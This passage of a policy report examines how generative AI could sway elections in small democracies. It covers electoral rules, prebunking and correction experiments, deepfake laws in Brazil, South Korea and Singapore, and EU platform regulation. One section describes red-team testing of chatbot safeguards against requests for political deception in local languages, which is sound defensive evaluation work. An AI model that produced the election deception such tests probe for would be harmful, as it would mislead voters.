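A small population alone does not seem to attract the worst manipulation. Cesarini describes the manipulation in Malta and Cyprus, both small countries, as lower-stakes. In Cyprus, Chinese-funded influencers posted in Greek but mostly praised Beijing and didn't intervene directly in the election.

One problem in Cyprus does fit the argument that smaller democracies are more exposed. Five anonymous advertising operations ran more than 450 political adverts in the final weeks of the campaign, and one published invented poll results just before the vote. When platforms closed their accounts, the operators opened others. A few hundred adverts can reach much of Cyprus, though they would go largely unnoticed in an American campaign.

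Four elections are too few to separate the effect of size from that of other differences between these countries. Monitors also miss more in the smallest countries, for the same reasons that distort the deepfake counts. Still, the comparison does not suggest that exposure rises steadily as countries get smaller.

### Electoral rules

A referendum's outcome can depend on turnout as well as the national margin. Moldova's referendum was valid only if at least a third of registered voters took part. Turnout was 50.7%, so to void the result, opponents would have had to keep about 520,000 more people at home, roughly a hundred times the number who would have had to switch sides to reverse it. Some countries require half of registered voters to take part. Under that rule, a campaign to keep people at home would have been far more dangerous, because people who never vote would have counted toward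 its goal and it would have had to persuade only a few more.

Parliamentary elections often have a threshold that parties must pass to win any seats. Suppose a party is 0.1 percentage points short of a 5% threshold in an election with as many votes as Moldova's referendum. It would need about 1,500 more votes, which would take 56,000 conversations at the larger effect. If the party then held the balance of power, those votes could decide who governs, even if the two leading parties were far apart in votes.

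Large countries can resemble small ones when they vote by constituency. An American congressional district or a British constituency has fewer voters than Moldova, and control of the national legislature may depend on a few such seats. In Hungary, Tisza won 71% of the seats with 56% of the list vote. With nine fewer seats, it would have lacked the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution, so even a campaign with no chance of keeping Orbán in office might have aimed to deny his successor that majority.

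A second round gives voters and journalists time to react to a fake released before the first. None of the 13 candidates in Poland's first round on 18 May 2025 won more than half of the vote, so the Państwowa Komisja Wyborcza called a runoff for 1 June. That left two weeks to expose such a fake. But after the first round, an attacker also knows which two candidates to target and how close the contest is likely to be.

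### Incumbents who control the media

A government with its own broadcasters can already reach the public through regular programming, so it doesn't need to rely on adverts that 0.9% of people click on. In such a country, AI mainly gives the government more material to broadcast, and there are fewer independent journalists to correct that material.

Until 2026, Hungary was the obvious European example of a smaller democracy that was easy to sway. *Captured vs. Fragmented. What Hungary and Bulgaria Reveal About Modern Elections* (Martin-Rozumiłowicz and Kužel, 2026) describes how public media, state advertising and friendly private outlets let Fidesz campaign permanently. It also explains how Tisza got around this by spreading local groups, called Tisza Islands, into rural areas where Orbán had been strongest, and by sending volunteers door to door. In July, after the change of government,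 the state channel M1 stopped its news broadcasts and apologised to viewers for years of lying.

In Bulgaria, no single party controlled the news, but state agencies distrusted one another and civil society groups, and officials who detected a foreign campaign had to pass their recommendations upwards before anyone could respond. Martin-Rozumiłowicz and Kužel add that even accurate warnings may fail when people don't trust whoever issues them. Bulgaria and Hungary are of similar size, so size doesn't explain their different weaknesses.

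Fidesz had many other problems, so Tisza's success doesn't prove that door-to-door campaigning defeats AI videos. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) similarly find that traditional influences outweighed generative AI in the elections of 2024. A poor economy or an unpopular leader can move a vote by ten points in a country of any size. In the arithmetic above, AI persuasion moves it by two to five points at most, and only if nearly everybody takes part. It could therefore decide a referendum as close as Moldova's, in a small country or a large one, but most elections aren't that close.

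## What can a small country do to protect its elections?

A small country can correct falsehoods faster, warn voters in advance, pass its own deepfake law and test AI systems in its language. Most of this is cheap, and experiments suggest that corrections and warnings work, though few of those experiments were in small languages. A small country alone will find it much harder to make a global platform act. EU members can rely on the European Commission for that, but it has been investigating TikTok over Romania's annulled election for almost two years without reaching a decision.

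### Correcting a fake before the vote

The easiest reform is probably to change the rules on election silence, which kept Slovak newsrooms from discussing the faked recording of Michal Šimečka in 2023. A parliament could let the media report during the silence period on whether a recording is genuine. Some broadcasters might use this exception to keep campaigning, so the law could limit them to repeating findings by the election commission or a recognised fact-checking group.

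An election commission can also prepare to respond to a fake recording. It needs someone with the authority to issue a denial late at night, contacts at every party and broadcaster, and genuine recordings of the main candidates for comparison. In Canada, a panel of five senior civil servants can inform the public about a serious threat to a federal election, so the decision doesn't fall to ministers who are running in it. Officials in a small country may be closer to the government, so a panel that included judges or opposition nominees might be easier to trust, and it would cost little more.

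Corrections change what people believe, at least when people see them. In 2021, Porter and Wood published 22 experiments from Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. On average, seeing a false claim raised belief in it by less than 0.07 points on a five-point scale, while seeing a fact-check lowered belief by 0.59. Many of the effects lasted more than two weeks. But the researchers showed the fact-check to every participant assigned to see it, and no newsroom can ensure that everyone it wants to reach sees its corrections. All four countries also have large electorates and conduct much of their politics in English or Spanish.

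### Warning voters in advance

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim, and explaining what is wrong with it, before they come across it. It suits elections because many of the lies are predictable. In almost any country, somebody will allege that dead people are voting or that officials are rigging the count.

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of AI-written warnings, reported in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*. Between 24 October and 4 November 2024, they recruited 5,432 registered American voters. Some read or discussed AI-written material that refuted rumours about voter fraud or errors in the electoral rolls. The control group got AI-written material on related but neutral subjects, such as how to plan a trip to the polls. Everyone then read two real articles that spread the rumours, including one about "ghost voters" in New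 Mexico, some of them supposedly more than 120 years old.

The warnings reduced belief in the rumours immediately, and the effect was still detectable when 4,385 of the participants answered again between 11 and 15 November. Participants also became less confident in some rumours that their warnings hadn't covered. Trust in the election rose before the vote, but the gain was smaller afterwards. Linegar and colleagues think the election result weakened the effect, because voters tend to trust an election more if their side wins.

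Nine in ten participants talked with a chatbot, and the rest read an article with the same content. The article reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did, but only about 540 people were assigned to read it, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. An election commission in a small country therefore probably doesn't need a chatbot that argues well in its language. It could have a model draft a page of text and pay a native speaker to correct it. The experiment is less useful for deciding when to issue a warning, since participants saw the rumours immediately afterwards instead of weeks later.

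Short videos about manipulation techniques are another option. In 2022, Roozenbeek and colleagues reported that such videos improved people's ability to recognise the techniques by about 5% in a trial with about 22,600 American YouTube users. A view cost as little as $0.05. At that price, showing a video once to each of a million voters would cost $50,000, which even a small election commission could afford.

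The evidence from smaller languages is thin and mixed. In autumn 2022, Google ran videos in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia to prepare people for false claims about Ukrainian refugees. The Associated Press reported that they worked best in Poland and had little or no discernible effect in Slovakia. This may be because Google dubbed the Slovak version instead of making one for Slovak viewers. If so, even a flawless translation may not be enough. Carey and colleagues found in 2025 that warnings raised confidence in elections in Brazil as well as the United States, so the method can work outside English, though Portuguese is a widely spoken language.

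### Do warnings make people doubt true information?

There is good evidence that some measures against misinformation also make people doubt accurate information. Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested common measures, including fact-checks and media literacy tips, on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The measures lowered belief in false claims but also made people more sceptical of true ones. In an American study from 2022, Ternovski and colleagues found that general warnings about deepfakes led people to disbelieve real political videos without making them better at spotting fakes.

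Even a small loss of trust can outweigh the benefit, because most of what people read is true. Suppose that a share p of the claims a voter sees are false, and that a warning lowers her chance of believing a false claim by F and a true one by T. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the warning helps only when

p × F > (1 − p) × T.

In a made-up case, 5 of 100 claims are false, and a warning lowers belief in false claims by 10 percentage points (F) and in true claims by 1 point (T). The warning prevents 0.5 false beliefs (5 × 0.10) but also 0.95 true ones (95 × 0.01), so it does more harm than good if believing a false claim and doubting a true one count equally. They often shouldn't, because a lie that the vote has moved to Tuesday is much worse than doubt about an ordinary news item.

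The objection is weaker against specific warnings. Linegar and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis of many experiments, which found that prebunking makes people better at telling reliable information from unreliable. The warnings they tested also raised trust in elections before the vote. An election commission would do better to explain how it removes dead people from the rolls than to tell voters that anything they see might be fake. It can also test a draft warning by showing it to a few hundred people along with a mixture of true and false claims, and drop the warning if belief in both falls equally.

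### Media education

Schools can teach the same skills over a longer period. Estonia has a compulsory upper secondary course on media and manipulation, but nobody has randomly assigned pupils to take it, so its effect is hard to separate from everything else about Estonian schools.

Better evidence comes from other countries. In Ukraine, the non-profit IREX trained about 15,000 adults in 2015 and 2016. A year and a half later, they were 13% more likely than similar untrained people to identify a fake news story correctly. However, IREX evaluated its own programme, and people who volunteer for such a course may differ from those who don't. Amar and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with more than 13,500 teenagers in the Indian state of Bihar. The classes improved pupils' ability to tell true from false information, and the improvement was still there four months later. A few online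 tips achieve less. Guess and colleagues (2020) found that they helped Americans and well-educated Indians but had no measurable effect in a rural Indian sample.

The course mainly requires teachers' time, and one that begins now won't help much in an election next spring. The risk to free expression is small as long as the ministry teaches pupils how to check a claim rather than which outlets to believe.

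### Laws against election deepfakes

A government can also ban deceptive AI content in campaigns, as Brazil, South Korea and Singapore have done. Singapore, with about 2.8 million registered voters, is the only small country of the three, but one party has governed it since 1959, so it is a weaker example of competitive democracy than the other two.

| | Brazil | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
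| What the law bans | Deepfakes in campaigns, plus other AI content without a label | Realistic AI-made campaign content, even with a label | Realistic AI-made or altered content that shows candidates saying or doing what they didn't |
| When | Throughout the campaign, with tighter limits for the last 72 hours | 90 days before the vote | From the start of the formal election period until polls close |
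| Heaviest penalty | Loss of candidacy or office | Seven years in prison | A year in prison, or a fine of 1 million Singapore dollars for a platform |

Brazil's experience shows how much a deepfake ban depends on the definition of a deepfake. *Brazil's Electoral Court Tightens Internet and AI Rules for 2026 Vote* (Mann, 2026) lists a ban on deepfakes, compulsory labels and new duties for platforms. But the court was still debating what a deepfake was in late August, when its deputy chief justice proposed a legal test (Ribeiro, 2026, *Brazil's electoral court is still arguing over what a deepfake actually is*). The question was urgent partly because of an AI avatar of the former president Jair Bolsonaro, which bypassed a ban on his communications by campaigning (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes*).

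More than 50 election cases depended on how Brazil's electoral court defined a deepfake, including cases over videos that simulated endorsements and reports of opinion polls that never took place, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026). The court agreed on a definition in early September, a month before the first round. Ribeiro reports that it then decided the most talked-about deepfake of the election did not meet that definition. A narrow definition protects satire and avatars that a politician has approved, but candidates had spent most of the year without knowing what the law allowed.

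South Korea has the strictest ban of the three and by far the largest enforcement record. Its election commission counted about 10,500 violations in the 2025 presidential campaign, up from 388 in the parliamentary election a year earlier. Most ended with a request to delete the post. The ban applies even to labelled content, so it can cover posts that deceive nobody. In the United States, a federal judge struck down a California law against election deepfakes in August 2025 because it violated freedom of speech.

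In Singapore, the orders that drew most attention during the May 2025 election campaign required Meta to block Facebook posts by foreigners. They were issued under a rule separate from the deepfake law and had nothing to do with AI. The deepfake law may have deterred candidates, but the fact that few fakes were reported isn't enough to tell whether it did.

A national law works best against politicians and supporters who act openly, and they produce most of the content that researchers can attribute. Such a law would not have caught the unknown forger of the Slovak recording. It also depends on officials who are willing to act against the government. In Orbán's Hungary, a vague ban on "deceptive" content would have given the authorities a new way to silence Magyar. The safest version for a small democracy is probably a narrow law that covers only realistic fakes of identifiable people, with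 a court deciding cases within a day or two.

### Testing AI systems in the local language

A small country can test how well chatbot safeguards work in its language without waiting for developers to publish results. Testers can write requests for political deception, send them to the most popular chatbots and have native speakers judge the replies. They should also include legitimate requests, such as help with a leaflet, as Anthropic's election test did.

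The cost is modest. If a model really failed on 1% of harmful requests, the chance that it would pass 300 in a row is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%,

so 300 harmful requests are enough to detect most failure rates above that. Adding 300 legitimate ones and testing five models gives 3,000 replies. If two people spend three minutes each on every reply, the work takes 300 hours, or about €12,000 at €40 an hour. The country would have to repeat the test when important new models come out, and longer conversations would cost more to judge.

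A finished set of requests is useful to other countries too. Institutes from Singapore, Kenya and elsewhere have already shared the work of testing models in ten languages, though they left out elections. The examples could also help strengthen models' refusals. Aziz and colleagues did this in small open-weight models with only a few dozen examples per language. Only its developer could make such changes to a closed model, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

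It would be fairest for developers to pay for testing, since they sell the product, but a developer that also chooses the testers might choose lenient ones. The European Commission funds its supervision of large platforms by charging them an annual fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. A similar fee could pay for native-speaking testers in every official language. Until then, the work falls to governments, universities and charities.

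Governments can also ask developers to publish their test results for each language. This takes almost no extra work if the developer has already run the tests, and it wouldn't restrict anyone's speech. But a country with a million inhabitants has little leverage over developers.

Detection is easier to share. The forensic specialists who examine a suspicious clip can work anywhere, so several countries could pay for one team on duty around the clock. Each country would supply a native speaker to explain what is said in a clip, and genuine and cloned recordings of its politicians for testing the tools. The EU already helps fund a network of regional centres for fact-checkers and researchers, which could host the team. The team should publish its error rates, because a false alarm from an official team could discredit a genuine recording of a corrupt minister.

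### What EU law requires of large platforms

Most of the stronger measures need help from other countries. In the EU, the Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users there, roughly a tenth of the population. These companies must assess the risks their services create for elections and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks. The Commission itself supervises compliance and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

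The law leaves the choice of measures largely to the companies. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) recommend moderators who know the local language and context, a dedicated team for each election, and fact-checking that covers all the EU's languages. The measures should start one to six months before the election period and continue for at least a month after the vote. Platforms should label deepfakes clearly and keep the label when someone shares the post. They should also consider how their rules affect political speech, parody and satire.

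These guidelines are recommendations, so a platform with no Maltese moderators hasn't automatically broken the law. On 10 November 2026, the Commission opened a consultation on a revised version that includes changes for generative AI and more protection for candidates (*Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*). EU DisinfoLab was still waiting for the final text in early December.

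The threshold of 45 million users is a problem for small countries because a service could sign up everyone in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania and still have only about 6 million users. DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* points out that Telegram did not have these duties when Romania voted, although it hosted channels with many thousands of followers.

Chatbots have begun to come under the same rules. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing risks to elections (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Stanusch and colleagues had questioned whether the law covers chatbots, since its definition of content moderation concerns material that users provide. The designation only partly settles this, because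 the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*), and it isn't yet clear how far they extend to answers the model gives from memory. The distinction could matter a great deal to Estonian voters, because a model that doesn't search is more likely to be wrong about local parties.

### The Romanian investigation

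The European Commission reacted quickly to Romania's election on 24 November 2024. It ordered TikTok to preserve evidence on 5 December and opened formal proceedings on 17 December, but progress has been slow since then. On 8 October 2026, a spokesman confirmed that the investigation was still running, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). The Commission's public list, updated in November, records no decision in the case.

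In other cases, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 and the shopping platform Temu €200 million in May 2026, but neither fine was for failing to protect an election. Its latest preliminary finding against TikTok, also from November, concerns mental health.

DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (2025) attributes the slow pace of enforcement partly to the complexity of the law and partly to politics, especially tensions with the United States over trade and the war in Ukraine. Regulators also have good reason to be careful, because punishing a platform for the way it showed a candidate's videos comes close to judging political speech and therefore requires solid evidence.

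The investigation has had some effect even without a fine. The Commission says its proceedings led TikTok to detect and label political accounts better, and TikTok announced a team of 120 experts for Romania's elections. But two Romanian members of the European Parliament called the Commission's slowness "a danger to democracy" (Romania Insider, 2026). In June 2026, a parliamentary committee called for binding tools and a full EU centre for democratic resilience (*Special committee adopts proposals to improve the European Democracy Shield*).

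### What Poland's vetoes changed

National governments also have to appoint a regulator, called a digital services coordinator, and give it powers. In January 2026, Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, vetoed the country's first bill to do this. The government split it in two, and in September he signed the part that appointed the head of the telecoms regulator as coordinator. That law took effect on 6 November, according to InternetUA's *Президент Польщі ветував законопроєкт про цифрові послуги* (2026). A week later, he vetoed the second part, which would have let officials order some illegal content to be blocked.

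President Nawrocki called the law's powers to remove online content censorship, while the government argued that his veto left young people exposed to dangerous material. The powers described in Notes from Poland's *Polish president vetoes law on removing harmful online content, warning of "censorship"* (2026) cover content such as violence, threats based on ethnicity or political affiliation, and incitement to suicide. They might have helped a candidate who received threats, but it isn't clear they would have covered a deepfake of her confessing to fraud.

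The veto doesn't affect the Commission's powers over large platforms in Poland, and the vetoed bill wouldn't have let Poland take over supervising their election duties. In August, the Polish government had to ask the Commission to fine Meta €250 million for failing to stop scam adverts. A lack of national powers can still matter during a campaign. EU DisinfoLab reports that Spain's coordinator lacked the powers to press platforms before the election of 29 November, when one in five of nearly 1,200 election-related TikTok videos spread claims of fraud.

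### Labels and political adverts

The EU's AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and requires people who publish a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. Satirical and artistic works need only a discreet notice. The marking and disclosure rules were both due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May EU lawmakers agreed to give developers until 2 December to add marking to generators already on the market.

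The disclosure duty doesn't cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and an anonymous forger will ignore it. Labels may not prevent the harm either, as Orbán's openly artificial phone-call video suggests. The Act also treats AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence how people vote, and these could include a campaign's persuasion chatbot. Under the same deal, developers and users of such systems won't have to meet duties such as risk management and human oversight until December 2027.

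A separate regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Adverts must show who paid for them and which election they concern. Advertisers may use personal data to target people only if those people have explicitly agreed, and sponsors from outside the EU may not buy adverts in the three months before a vote. Meta and Google decided the rules were too difficult to follow and stopped accepting political adverts in the EU.

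The withdrawal made it harder to reach a small country's whole electorate cheaply, and in Hungary it hurt the side that had spent most. But a new party with little money also lost a legal way to introduce itself, while Fidesz still had friendly broadcasters. Adverts that get past the filters may not appear in the public archives of political advertising, so researchers can miss them. The ban could also stop a civil society group from paying to promote a warning about election falsehoods, if the company's software classifies the warning as political.

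### Leverage inside and outside the EU

Membership of the EU makes the size of a country's own market less important. Suppose a platform earns €20 billion a year worldwide, of which €10 million comes from one small country. If that country threatens to shut the platform out, the company risks €10 million a year. The Commission can threaten a fine of up to

6% × €20 billion = €1.2 billion.

As an illustration, even if the company thinks there is only a 5% chance of the full fine, its expected loss is €60 million. But the threat weakens each year that the Romanian case remains undecided. A small member state also can't make the Commission start an investigation, or finish one before the next election.

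Moldova has no such backing, and platforms didn't act on most of its takedown requests in 2025. It could copy the Digital Services Act into its own law, but that wouldn't give the Commission power to fine platforms on Moldova's behalf. A group of small countries could agree on the same rules and present them together, though ten markets worth €10 million each would total only €100 million.

EU members also get information that others lack, such as the number of moderators for each language. A government outside the EU could ask platforms for the same figures. Producing them would take little effort and would not require a platform to remove any posts. If a platform refused, election observers could at least report that nobody outside the company knew whether it employed any moderators who could read the country's language.
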